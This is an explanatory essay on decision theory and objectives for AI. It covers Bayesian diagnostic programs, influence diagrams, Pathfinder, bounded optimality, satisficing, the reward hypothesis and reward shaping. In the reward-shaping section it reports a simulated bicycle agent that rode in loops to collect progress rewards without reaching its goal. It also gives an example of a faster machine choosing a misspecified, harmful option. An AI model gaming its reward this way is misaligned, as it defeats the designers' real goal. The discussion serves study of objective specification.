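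Expected utility is most defensible as a normative theory. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't describe people well, and they cite many experiments in which people consistently depart from it. They regard these departures as a reason to use the theory, just as people's limited ability to do sums in their heads is a reason to use calculators. Some defenders of certainty factors had argued instead that a program should reason as people do. Henrion and colleagues reply that there was almost no evidence that certainty factors described human reasoning any better.

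The difference affects what counts as success for an expert system. Heckerman and colleagues say that traditional systems mimic experts' recommendations and so tend to reproduce their mistakes. They wanted a system that combined the expert's knowledge more accurately than the expert could. This approach still depends on human judgement. Instead of asking a specialist which treatment is best, the analyst asks for smaller judgements, such as how often a disease causes a fever or how bad a side effect is, and calculates the best treatment from them. The result can be better than the specialist's own decision if the smaller judgements are sound, but the calculation can't correct a mistaken judgement about what matters.

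### The early Bayesian programs

Decision theory was not new to medical computing in the 1980s. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed a probabilistic method of diagnosis in 1959, more than a decade before MYCIN. It used Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of a disease given the findings is

P(disease | findings) = P(findings | disease) × P(disease) / P(findings).

P(disease) is the prior probability, meaning how likely the disease is before anyone examines the patient. The theorem is useful because doctors usually find it easier to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how often the symptom indicates the disease.

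A program that used the theorem in full would need an impossible number of estimates. With ten possible diseases, any of which may occur together, and twenty findings, it would need over a billion. The early programs therefore assumed that each patient had exactly one of the diseases and that, once the disease was known, one finding gave no further information about another. These assumptions reduce the number of estimates to 209.

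The simplified method could work very well. A program by de Dombal and colleagues diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly in over 90 per cent of cases on average, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for experienced doctors. But critics doubted that the method would work outside such small fields and nicknamed it "Idiot's Bayes". The method's second assumption is often false. If two findings nearly always occur together and each doubles the odds of a disease, the program multiplies the odds by four when it should only double them. One group of researchers found that a program became markedly less accurate as they added findings and traced the decline to this kind of error.

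Other objections were that many of the programs were awkward to use and that their arithmetic did not resemble the way doctors explained their reasoning. MYCIN's rules looked more natural, and by the early 1970s many researchers had lost interest in probability.

The rules had hidden assumptions of their own. MYCIN did not use prior probabilities, so it in effect treated all infections as equally common. That can be a serious mistake. In a lymph-node sample, Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, can look like mononucleosis, a common and mostly harmless infection, and a pathologist must consider how much rarer Hodgkin's disease is.

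Rules also handle competing explanations badly. A sneezing person may have a cold or an allergy. If there is a cat in the room, an allergy becomes more likely and a cold less likely, although the cat has no effect on colds. This inference follows from the laws of probability, but a rule-based system needs special rules for it, much as Clancey's umbrella example needed them for combinations of evidence.

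### Influence diagrams

In 1988, Horvitz, Breese and Henrion surveyed these problems in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* and argued that decision theory had become practical for expert systems. Much of their argument relied on diagrams that let a designer specify which variables depend on which others, so that a program no longer had to assume that all findings were independent.

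A belief network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow represents a direct dependence. The designer estimates the probabilities for each node given only the nodes with arrows pointing to it. An influence diagram adds nodes for decisions and a node for the utility of the result. Arrows into a decision node show what the decision-maker will know when making that decision.

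*From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) describes an influence diagram for an airline that has received a report of smoke from an engine. The airline can replace the engine immediately, which is expensive but will probably keep the aircraft on schedule, or try to repair it in place, which is cheaper but may fail and cause a delay. The type of fault affects how much smoke appears and whether a repair will work. The utility node represents how the airline weighs delays against costs.

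Wellman and colleagues also give some illustrative probabilities for one possible fault, in a bearing:

| | Heavy smoke | Moderate smoke | No smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bearing fault** | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **No bearing fault** | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

Suppose that 2 per cent of such engines have a bearing fault. By Bayes' theorem, a report of heavy smoke raises the probability to

(0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.60.

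Moderate smoke raises the probability only to about 0.04. If the airline's costs make replacement worthwhile above a probability of 0.25, it should replace the engine after heavy smoke and attempt a repair after moderate smoke. If delays later become more expensive, the airline changes the utility node, which moves the threshold without changing the probabilities. A hospital that wanted to prescribe fewer antibiotics could have adjusted such a system in the same way, whereas in MYCIN it would have had to revise the rules one by one.

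Changing the weights is easy only for considerations already in the diagram. An influence diagram for heart surgery in Henrion and colleagues' article has a utility node that depends on years of life, quality of life and cost. A program using it would give no weight to the burden on the patient's family unless someone had counted that under quality of life. Henrion and colleagues accept that every model is incomplete. They recommend varying a model's numbers to see which ones could change the decision, and spending the most effort on those.

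### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, was one of the most ambitious of the new systems. It helped pathologists with the difficult task of identifying diseases from samples of lymph-node tissue. In one study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, specialists changed general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65 per cent of cases. Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features. A pathologist entered what they saw under the microscope, and the program listed possible diseases with their probabilities.

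The researchers expected the simplified Bayesian method to perform badly and tried several alternatives. Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, compared Bayes' theorem with a method of updating odds and with another related to the Dempster–Shafer theory, in which evidence supports sets of hypotheses. He evaluated the results using decision theory, which can count a fatal mistake as worse than a trivial one. According to Henrion and colleagues, the Bayesian version did significantly better than versions using certainty factors or Dempster–Shafer theory. The researchers returned to the simplified Bayesian method and later replaced it with a network that represented dependences between features.

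*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (1992) reports that in the final phase of testing the program was at least as accurate as Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who helped develop it and whose knowledge it contained. This fits the claim that a program can combine an expert's separate judgements at least as well as the expert can, although a comparison with one person can't show how the program would rank among specialists generally. Pathfinder is also evidence against the old objection that probability was impractical for large systems, since its latest version used more than 14,000 probabilities. Most of these came from expert judgement because experiments would have taken too long and cost too much.

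Pathfinder also recommended which feature to look at next by calculating the value of information. A test has value if its result might change the decision. Both patients in the example have a 0.3 probability of disease. With a perfect test, the doctor could treat each patient only if the disease were present, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 points. Without the test, the doctor would leave the second patient untreated, for a gain of zero, so the test is worth 13.5 points. The doctor would treat the first patient without the test, for an expected gain of 10, so the test is worth only 3.5. If the expense and discomfort of the test are equivalent to losing 5 points, the second patient should have it and the first should not.

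The full calculation would consider every possible sequence of observations, but there are far too many, so Pathfinder considered one feature at a time, as though the pathologist would have to make a diagnosis immediately after observing it. This shortcut can miss a pair of tests that are useful only together. Nathwani was almost always impressed by the program's suggestions, but the researchers had not yet measured how much the shortcut reduced accuracy.

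### Asking people for their utilities

To calculate expected utilities, Pathfinder needed a utility for every combination of the disease a patient had and the disease the pathologist diagnosed. With more than 60 diseases, there are more than 3,600 combinations. Some mistakes hardly matter. If a pathologist mistakes a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, the patient takes a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. But mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis is often fatal.

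For the serious outcomes, the researchers asked Nathwani a question much like the one in the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease but a pathologist had diagnosed mononucleosis. A magic pill would cure him with probability 1 − *p* and kill him immediately and painlessly with probability *p*. He gave the value of *p* at which he would not care whether he took the pill, and the researchers took 1 − *p* as the utility of the outcome.

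This question doesn't work well for minor outcomes, because few people can say whether they would accept a three-in-a-million or a six-in-a-million chance of death to avoid a course of antibiotics. The researchers instead asked Nathwani how much he would pay to avoid various small risks of death. His answers implied that he would pay about $20 to avoid each one-in-a-million chance, a unit that the decision analyst Ronald Howard called a micromort. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, taking them was equivalent to 5 micromorts and had a utility of 1 − 0.000005 = 0.999995.

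The conversion is valid only for small risks. A person who would accept $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not accept $10 million for certain death. In Howard's model, the price of a risk rises in proportion to the risk at first and then much faster, until no amount of money is enough. Nathwani, a specialist who knew the consequences of these diagnoses well, gave answers that were consistent only to within a factor of two, even over the range where prices should have been proportional.

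People's choices can change with how the options are described. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a risk of immediate death. Radiation was chosen by 18 per cent of participants when the researchers described the results as the number of patients who lived, and by 44 per cent when they described the same results as the number who died. No single utility function for the outcomes could produce both patterns, because the outcomes and their probabilities were identical in both descriptions.

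Such inconsistencies may be errors. People are poor at judging small probabilities, are easily swayed by wording and often can't imagine how they would feel in a condition they have never had. If that is the whole explanation, careful questioning should help. Decision analysts break an outcome into attributes such as pain, cost and years of life, ask about each in several ways and point out contradictions for the person to resolve. Another possible explanation is that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and form one in response to the question. In that case the analyst is helping to create the utility function, and different questions might have led to a different one. The experiments don't rule out either explanation, and both may be true of the same person.

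Heckerman and colleagues thought that a diagnostic program should reflect the patient's preferences, but questioning every patient would have been slow and expensive, so they used Nathwani's answers as those of a representative patient. When they changed the utilities to suit a different patient, the program's choice of diagnosis could change significantly, but its suggestions about what to examine next seemed much more stable. In an informal comparison, these suggestions were often similar even when the researchers replaced Nathwani's utilities with a crude scale that only penalised confusing a benign disease with a malignant one.

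The researchers therefore let Pathfinder recommend observations but not diagnoses. It reported the probability of each disease, and the patient and doctors had to decide what to do.

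## Rationality under limited computing power

Pathfinder's builders had too many sequences of observations to compare, and no single set of utilities suited every patient. An infinitely fast computer would have solved only the first problem, though people might describe either by saying that optimal behaviour is hard to specify.

In some tasks, almost all the difficulty lies in either computing the best choice or specifying the objective. In chess the objective is easy to state, but nobody can compute the best move in most positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon noted that an exhaustive analysis of the game would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. The patient choosing between two drugs, one of which can damage hearing, can do the calculation in a few seconds but will struggle to decide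 how bad hearing loss would be.

Computer scientists have made progress on the first difficulty by changing the definition of rationality. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compare four definitions as possible targets for AI research and argue that only bounded optimality is suitable.

### Perfect, calculative and metalevel rationality

Suppose a machine can run either of two programs. Program A takes 1 second and gives an answer worth 8. Program B takes 5 seconds and gives the best possible answer, worth 10. Each second of delay reduces the value of the answer by 0.6.

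A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. In the example, it would give B's answer immediately and score 10. No program can do this, because working out the answer takes time. A perfectly rational agent must also instantly work out everything that follows from the facts it knows. Savage recognised this problem in his own theory. A person who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, remarks that we can't maximise utility even on a chessboard, which is fully visible and tiny compared with the real world.

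Calculative rationality is less demanding. It only requires an agent to eventually return the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. Program B does this, and scores 10 − 5 × 0.6 = 7.0 after the penalty for delay. Many AI researchers worked towards this standard by designing a program that would find the right answer if given enough time, then looking for ways to speed it up. But the right answer can come far too late to be useful. Russell and Subramanian say that a calculatively rational chess program might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose its move.

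Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called Type II rationality, takes into account the resources used in thinking. For each decision, a metalevel-rational agent picks the best combination of computation and action, so in the example it would compare the two programs and run A. But the comparison is itself a computation. If it takes 1 second, A's answer arrives after 2 seconds and the machine scores 8 − 2 × 0.6 = 6.8, which is worse than running either program without comparing them. Choosing which computations to run is often harder than solving the original problem.

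Rough versions of metalevel reasoning are still useful. Russell built game-playing programs that estimate which computations would improve the decision fastest and do those first. Similarly, a good chess player doesn't work out how to win after a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. These methods can work well, but a given shortcut isn't guaranteed to be the best one available.

### Bounded optimality

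The first three definitions set a standard for actions or for the computations behind them. Russell and Subramanian set one for programs, since a program is what a designer actually controls. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected value in the environments it will face:

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L*(*M*)</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

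Here *M* is the machine, *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of possible environments with a probability for each. *V* is the expected utility of the history that results when *M* runs program *l* in one of these environments. "Argmax" means the program that makes *V* largest. The formula for perfect rationality is the same except that the maximum is over all policies, including those that no program on the machine could carry out in time.

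When delay has a fixed cost per second, *c*, a program that takes *t* seconds to give an answer of quality *q* has a value of *q* − *ct*. In the example,

A: 8 − 0.6 × 1 = 7.4

B: 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7.0.

If A and B are the only possible programs, A is therefore the bounded-optimal one, although B gives the better answer. Running A and then B would be worse than running either alone, because B's answer would arrive after 6 seconds and score only 6.4. The designer compares the programs once, before the machine starts work, so the machine doesn't have to repeat the comparison at every decision.

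The result depends on both the penalty for delay and the machine's speed. B would score higher than A if the penalty were less than 0.5 a second, or if the machine were more than 20 per cent faster. On a machine twice as fast, A would score 7.7 and B 8.5.

A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them must be the best, but it may be too hard to find. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory for its program. That is about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is 2 to the power of about 67 million. Bounded optimality removes the demand for impossible behaviour, but the designer still has a very hard search problem.

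### The mail-sorting simulation

To show that the search is sometimes manageable, Russell and Subramanian analysed a machine that reads postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine jams if it hasn't dealt with the current one by then. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a letter in the wrong bin 0. The machine can also put a letter in a reject bin, which is at least as good as putting it in the wrong one.

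Russell and Subramanian assumed that the designer could choose from 40 neural networks, which take between 1 and 40 seconds to read a postcode. Slower networks are more accurate, with diminishing returns. In the main simulation, a 1-second network is right about 59 per cent of the time, a 2-second network about 83 per cent and a 5-second network about 99 per cent. An existing sorter used a single network. Russell and Subramanian instead let the machine run several in turn, from fastest to slowest, and act on the best answer it had when the next letter arrived.

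There are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possible sequences in order of quality. The designer doesn't have to check them all, because the designer can build the best sequence ending with a given network at a given time from the best shorter sequences. Russell and Subramanian used this fact to find the best sequence efficiently and prove that it was optimal for this kind of machine.

The best sequence and the best single network both reached their peak performance when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, its advantage came from rejecting fewer of them, since a fast network had usually produced some answer even if a slower one had not finished. The sequence also did much better when letters arrived at irregular intervals. These results show that a designer can improve a machine's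 decisions by planning how it uses its time, but they come from a simulation with an assumed accuracy curve, so they don't show how much a real sorting office would gain.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a 20 per cent faster machine reversed the choice between A and B. Computer scientists who study algorithms avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors. For example, one program might sort *n* items in *n* log *n* steps and another in *n*² steps. To keep up, the second program needs a machine about 100 times as fast for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million, so no fixed increase in speed is enough for every *n*.

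Russell and Subramanian apply the same idea to agents. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some fixed number *k* such that, on a machine *k* times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. In the version they mainly use, this must hold for all environments above some level of complexity, and they judge each program by its worst result at each level. A program that meets this standard is basically sound and at most needs better hardware. (If *k* were enormous, of course, this would be little comfort.)

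They also describe a universal program, which works without knowing the deadline in advance but needs a machine four times as fast to guarantee results as good as those of a program designed for that deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the deadline turns out to be *t* seconds. The first deadline on the list that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*, and together with all the earlier ones it adds up to less than 4*t*. The faster machine can therefore finish all those programs within *t* seconds, and one of them is at least as good as anything the original machine could have run in that time.

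If there is no deadline but an answer loses value at a steady rate as time passes, the universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian solve this with an aspiration level, a quality of answer at which the program stops looking for a better one.

### Simon's satisficing

The aspiration level comes from Simon's work in the 1950s. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has clear and extensive knowledge, stable preferences and enough skill in computation to find the best available option. Simon proposed that people instead satisfice, which means they consider options until they find one that meets their aspiration level, then take it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least $300,000 without trying to work out whether a better one will come next month.

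Satisficing can save a lot of computation, but the result depends on the threshold, or aspiration level. Suppose a machine tries program A first and then, if necessary, program B. If the aspiration level for the answer's quality is 7.5, the machine stops after A and scores 7.4, the bounded-optimal result. If the level is 9, it rejects A's answer, runs B as well and scores 6.4. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers had calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they object that this work left the rest of the agent's design fixed and never produced a general method for designing agents with limited resources.

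Simon and the bounded-optimality researchers also had different aims. Simon wanted to know how people solve complicated problems with limited time and knowledge, whereas Russell wanted a standard for machines and saw no reason to copy people. The two lines of work have since moved closer. *Resource-rational analysis* treats human cognition as making the best use of limited computational resources, and Russell says that many of people's apparent mistakes may be what a well-designed program would produce on human hardware.

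In a 1978 passage quoted in Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction*, Simon wrote that a decision-maker can satisfice by finding either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Neither approach is better in general. Pathfinder's shortcut of considering one feature at a time found the best choice for a simplified world.

Aspiration levels can also make an objective easier to write. The designer of a spam filter might maximise its accuracy while requiring that it wrongly block no more than one message in 1,000 and take no more than a tenth of a second. The designer doesn't have to decide how much accuracy a tenth of a second is worth. But someone has to choose the limits, and a filter that meets them can still be bad in a way nobody thought to measure.

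### Whether bounded optimality helps with objectives

Bounded optimality doesn't help with the second difficulty, stating the right objective. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent and as defining the designer's problem. The numbers 8, 10 and 0.6 also came from outside the agent, and the formula gives no reason to doubt them. The designer must also specify how much each second of delay matters, which isn't necessary for an agent that thinks instantly.

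The mail sorter's objective, for example, scores a misdirected birthday card and a misdirected court summons both as 0. If the difference matters to the post office, a better sequence of networks won't help unless someone changes the scores. Russell and Subramanian also prove a limit on how much value a program loses when its designer has to learn the networks and estimate their accuracy from examples. The limit accounts for errors in both the learning and the estimates, but not for errors in the given utility function, because the loss is measured with that function.

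A faster machine can't lower the best achievable score if it can still do everything the slower one could. But this guarantee applies only to the score as written. Suppose B's answer has a harmful side effect that the designer forgot to count, so it is really worth 3 instead of 10. On the original machine the designer picks A, and the mistake makes no difference. On a machine twice as fast, B has the higher written score, 8.5 against 7.7, so the designer switches to B. The owner then gets a real value of 3 − 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, compared with 7.4 before the upgrade.

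The figures are invented, and a faster machine could just as easily lead to a program that serves the owner better. The outcome depends on how the written objective differs from the intended one. Russell treats limited computation and badly specified objectives as separate problems. He offers bounded optimality as an answer to the first, and says that the risk from AI comes from extremely competent machines with objectives whose solutions people turn out not to like.

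## Goals, costs and rewards as ways to write an objective

The simplest way to write an objective is as a goal, a condition on the outcome that a program can check with a yes-or-no test. *Agent Design Space* uses a coffee-delivery robot to illustrate two kinds. An achievement goal, such as Sam having coffee, has to be true at the end, while a maintenance goal, such as not hurting anyone, has to be true throughout.

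A yes-or-no test can't rank one success above another. A robot that takes three hours does as well on the coffee test as one that takes three minutes. Yes-or-no tests also suit some tasks badly, such as cleaning up a lab, which a robot can do only to some degree. Maximising the probability of passing the test doesn't always help. A tutoring program that maximised the probability that a student knows a concept would keep teaching and testing as long as there was any doubt, which would be very annoying.

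A ranking of outcomes adds some detail. For example, Sam might prefer cappuccino to black coffee, and black coffee to tea. But the designer needs numbers, not just a ranking, to determine whether Sam would wait another ten minutes for the cappuccino.

Control engineers usually write the numbers as costs. For a robot that follows a planned path, a common choice is to add up

*qe*² + *ρu*²

over every moment of the journey, where *e* is the robot's distance from the path, *u* is the effort of its motors, and *q* and *ρ* are weights that the designer chooses. Squaring the distance affects what the robot does. Being 4 centimetres off the path once costs 16*q*, while being 1 centimetre off on four occasions costs only 4*q*, so the robot will accept several small errors to avoid a large one. Without the squares, the two would cost the same. Engel and Babuška, in *On-line Reinforcement Learning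 for Nonlinear Motion Control*, note that researchers had carried the quadratic form over into reinforcement learning, and that the literature gave no reason for it beyond the parallel with control theory.

A utility function can score a complete outcome, including everything that happened along the way. For example, it could give a lower score to a week in which Sam got the same drink every day. But a machine that learns by trial and error would receive only one score, at the end, and have to work out which of its thousands of actions led to it. A reward function instead gives a score at every step. This makes learning easier, but each score usually depends only on what is happening at that step.

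### Markov decision processes and discounting

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has six parts:

- a set of states, *S*
- a set of actions, *A*
- a transition function, *T*, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action
- a reward function, *R*
- a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1
- a starting state, *s*₀.

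"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current step. In the robot vacuum cleaner's two-square world, a state specifies which square the robot is on and which squares are dirty, so there are eight states. The reward could be the number of clean squares.

The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of the discounted return,

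*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …,

where *r*ₖ is the reward that arrives after *k* steps. If *γ* is less than 1, the return stays finite even when the task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9.

The discount factor can look like a technical setting, but it is part of the objective. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 6 after one step or a reward of 10 after five steps, but not both. The two options have these returns:

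| Discount factor | 6 after one step | 10 after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.40 | 5.90 |
| 0.8 | 4.80 | 3.28 |

The robot waits for the larger reward when *γ* is 0.9 and takes the smaller one when *γ* is 0.8. The switch comes at about 0.88, where 10*γ*⁵ equals 6*γ*. A designer who lowered the discount factor just to speed up learning could therefore change the robot's choice.

The effect of a discount factor also depends on how long a step lasts. *CycleRL* (2026) describes a controller that makes 50 decisions a second to steer and balance a bicycle. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away is 500 steps away, and a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce it to less than 1 per cent of its value.

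### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined this idea with a thought experiment. Alice has to choose rewards that will lead Bob, who learns to maximise reward, to do a task she has in mind. She can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of description, no Markov reward function can express some tasks.

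One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a bathroom with a red cloth and a blue cloth. To avoid spreading germs, it must use one cloth in the kitchen and the other in the bathroom, but it doesn't matter which is which. Let *K* be the reward for a cloth in the kitchen and *B* the reward for a cloth in the bathroom. The four policies earn these totals on each round:

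| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | *K*(red) + *B*(blue) |
| Blue | Red | Yes | *K*(blue) + *B*(red) |
| Red | Red | No | *K*(red) + *B*(red) |
| Blue | Blue | No | *K*(blue) + *B*(blue) |

The two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones. Whatever rewards Alice chooses, some unhygienic policy will earn at least as much as one of the hygienic ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both bathroom rewards by the same factor.

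This task is precise, and Alice can express it if she changes the description of the state. If the state also includes which cloth the robot used last, she can penalise using that cloth again. The result therefore limits what rewards can express under a given description of the state, and a designer can often avoid that limit by adding memory to the description.

To see how often a reward function cannot express a task, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, treating each set as a task. Most of the environments had four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some of the tasks were impossible to express. The proportion of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people care about, so these proportions are weak evidence about ordinary engineering.

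They also found an efficient method that takes a task and an environment and either produces a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They tried it on a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the robot sometimes slipped sideways. Alice's acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A learner trained on the method's rewards quickly found one of these policies, while the conventional rewards, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour.

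The method requires Alice to know the environment exactly. Abel and colleagues proved that a reward function can express a task in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. This could be a problem for a company that wants to use the same reward function in robots for many homes.

### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including lotteries over histories, and start from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If the preferences satisfy these axioms, every history has a utility. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on the whole history, so it isn't necessarily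 a Markov reward.

To guarantee a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal *γ*-indifference. Take two possible futures and put the same step, *t*, in front of both. The axiom requires this to multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor *γ*(*t*) between 0 and 1. The extra step can weaken the preference or remove it, but not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some utility function represents them and has the form

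*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*)*u*(*h*),

where *h* is the rest of the history. Both the reward *r* and the discount factor *γ* depend only on the step *t*. If *γ*(*t*) is always 1, the formula gives an ordinary sum of rewards, and if it is some smaller constant, it gives the usual discounted return.

The cloth task violates the fifth axiom. If the robot has used the red cloth in the kitchen, Alice wants it to use the blue one in the bathroom, but if it has used the blue cloth in the kitchen, she wants the red one in the bathroom. The earlier step reverses her preference between the same two futures, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

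Some goals that set a limit break one of the original axioms instead. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the expected number of complaints is no more than one a day. A slow route produces 6 deliveries and no complaints a day. A fast route produces 10 deliveries and 2 complaints, so the owner prefers the slow one. Now suppose that, whichever route the owner chooses, there is an even chance that the robot will spend the day in its dock, with no deliveries and no complaints. The slow route then has an expected 3 deliveries and no complaints. The fast route has an expected 5 deliveries and 1 complaint, which is within the limit, so the owner prefers it. This violates independence, because adding the same chance of a day in the dock to both options reversed the preference.

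One response is that the owner is inconsistent and should decide how many deliveries a complaint is worth. Another is that limits like this are common and sensible, so the reward hypothesis doesn't cover everything people mean by a goal. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis as a whole, but with their theorem, anyone who rejects it on these grounds can point to the axiom they reject.

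A designer who wants to keep such goals can use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that multiple rewards can always characterise a set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that choose the same action whenever they are in the same state. In the cloth example, one reward could count uses of the red cloth and another could count uses of the blue, and Alice could require one use of each in every round. She would no longer have a single number to maximise, and her preferences would still break at least one of the axioms.

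As with utilities, someone still has to choose the numbers. Abel and colleagues repeat an earlier remark that it is hard to put a meaningful price on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. (Developers of language models often train a network on human judgements to supply the rewards.)

### Intermediate rewards

Even a correct reward function can be almost useless for learning. If a robot receives a reward only when it reaches a distant goal, it has to get there by accident before it has anything to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for signs of progress. This practice, called reward shaping, borrows from behavioural psychology. The reward function then both defines the task and guides the learner towards a way of doing it.

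Discounting makes distant goals even harder to learn. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the robot earns more per step for standing still in the finish zone than for riding, so arriving earlier gives it a higher total. But the designers used a discount factor of 0.99, so a distant finish adds very little to the return. Suppose riding earns 1 point per step, standing at the finish earns 2, and the finish is 500 steps away. Riding forever has a return of 100. Stopping at the finish adds at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰/(1 − 0.99), or about 0.66. The designers therefore rely on the frequent rewards for riding to guide learning over long distances.

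The controller in *CycleRL* also depends on frequent rewards. It receives a fixed reward for every step the bicycle stays up, and more for keeping to the requested speed and heading. The learning algorithm saves engineers from deriving the control rules by hand, but *CycleRL* acknowledges that they must still make important decisions about reward shaping.

A poorly chosen reward can lead an agent to behave in ways its designers did not want. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in loops, because part of each loop earned a reward for moving closer to the goal and the rest carried no penalty. The agent could therefore keep collecting rewards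 without ever reaching the goal.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the bicycle to illustrate the danger of rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. It also quotes a warning from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use rewards to specify what the agent should achieve, and to put knowledge about how to achieve it elsewhere. This is good advice for avoiding loops, but the designer still has the original problem of a reward too rare to learn from.

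### Potential-based shaping

A method from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lets designers reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential function, Φ, which gives each state a number. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that the potential rises as the bicycle gets closer. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

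*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose first no discounting, so *γ* is 1. A bicycle 100 metres from the goal moves to 90 metres away and then back. If it earns a point for each metre of progress and loses nothing for moving away, it gains 10 points on every loop. With the potential-based reward, it gains 10 on the way in and loses 10 on the way out.

The proof for discounted rewards uses a telescoping sum, in which most of the terms cancel. Over a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

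[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + *γ*ⁿ⁻¹[*γ*Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contains *γ*Φ(*s*₁), and the second, once multiplied by *γ*, contains −*γ*Φ(*s*₁). These cancel, as does every later pair, which leaves

*γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the task goes on indefinitely, *γ* is less than 1 and the potentials stay within some fixed range, the first term shrinks to zero. The shaping rewards therefore change the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The policies stay in the same order, and the best one is still the best. (If the task ends, the designer should give every final state a potential of zero. Otherwise, the remaining term depends on where the agent finishes.)

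Some individual rewards can look strange. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bicycle that stands still 100 metres from the goal receives −99 + 100 = 1 point at every step. Over unlimited time, those points have a discounted total of 100. A bicycle that rides to the goal and stays there also receives shaping rewards with a discounted total of 100, so standing still gives no advantage.

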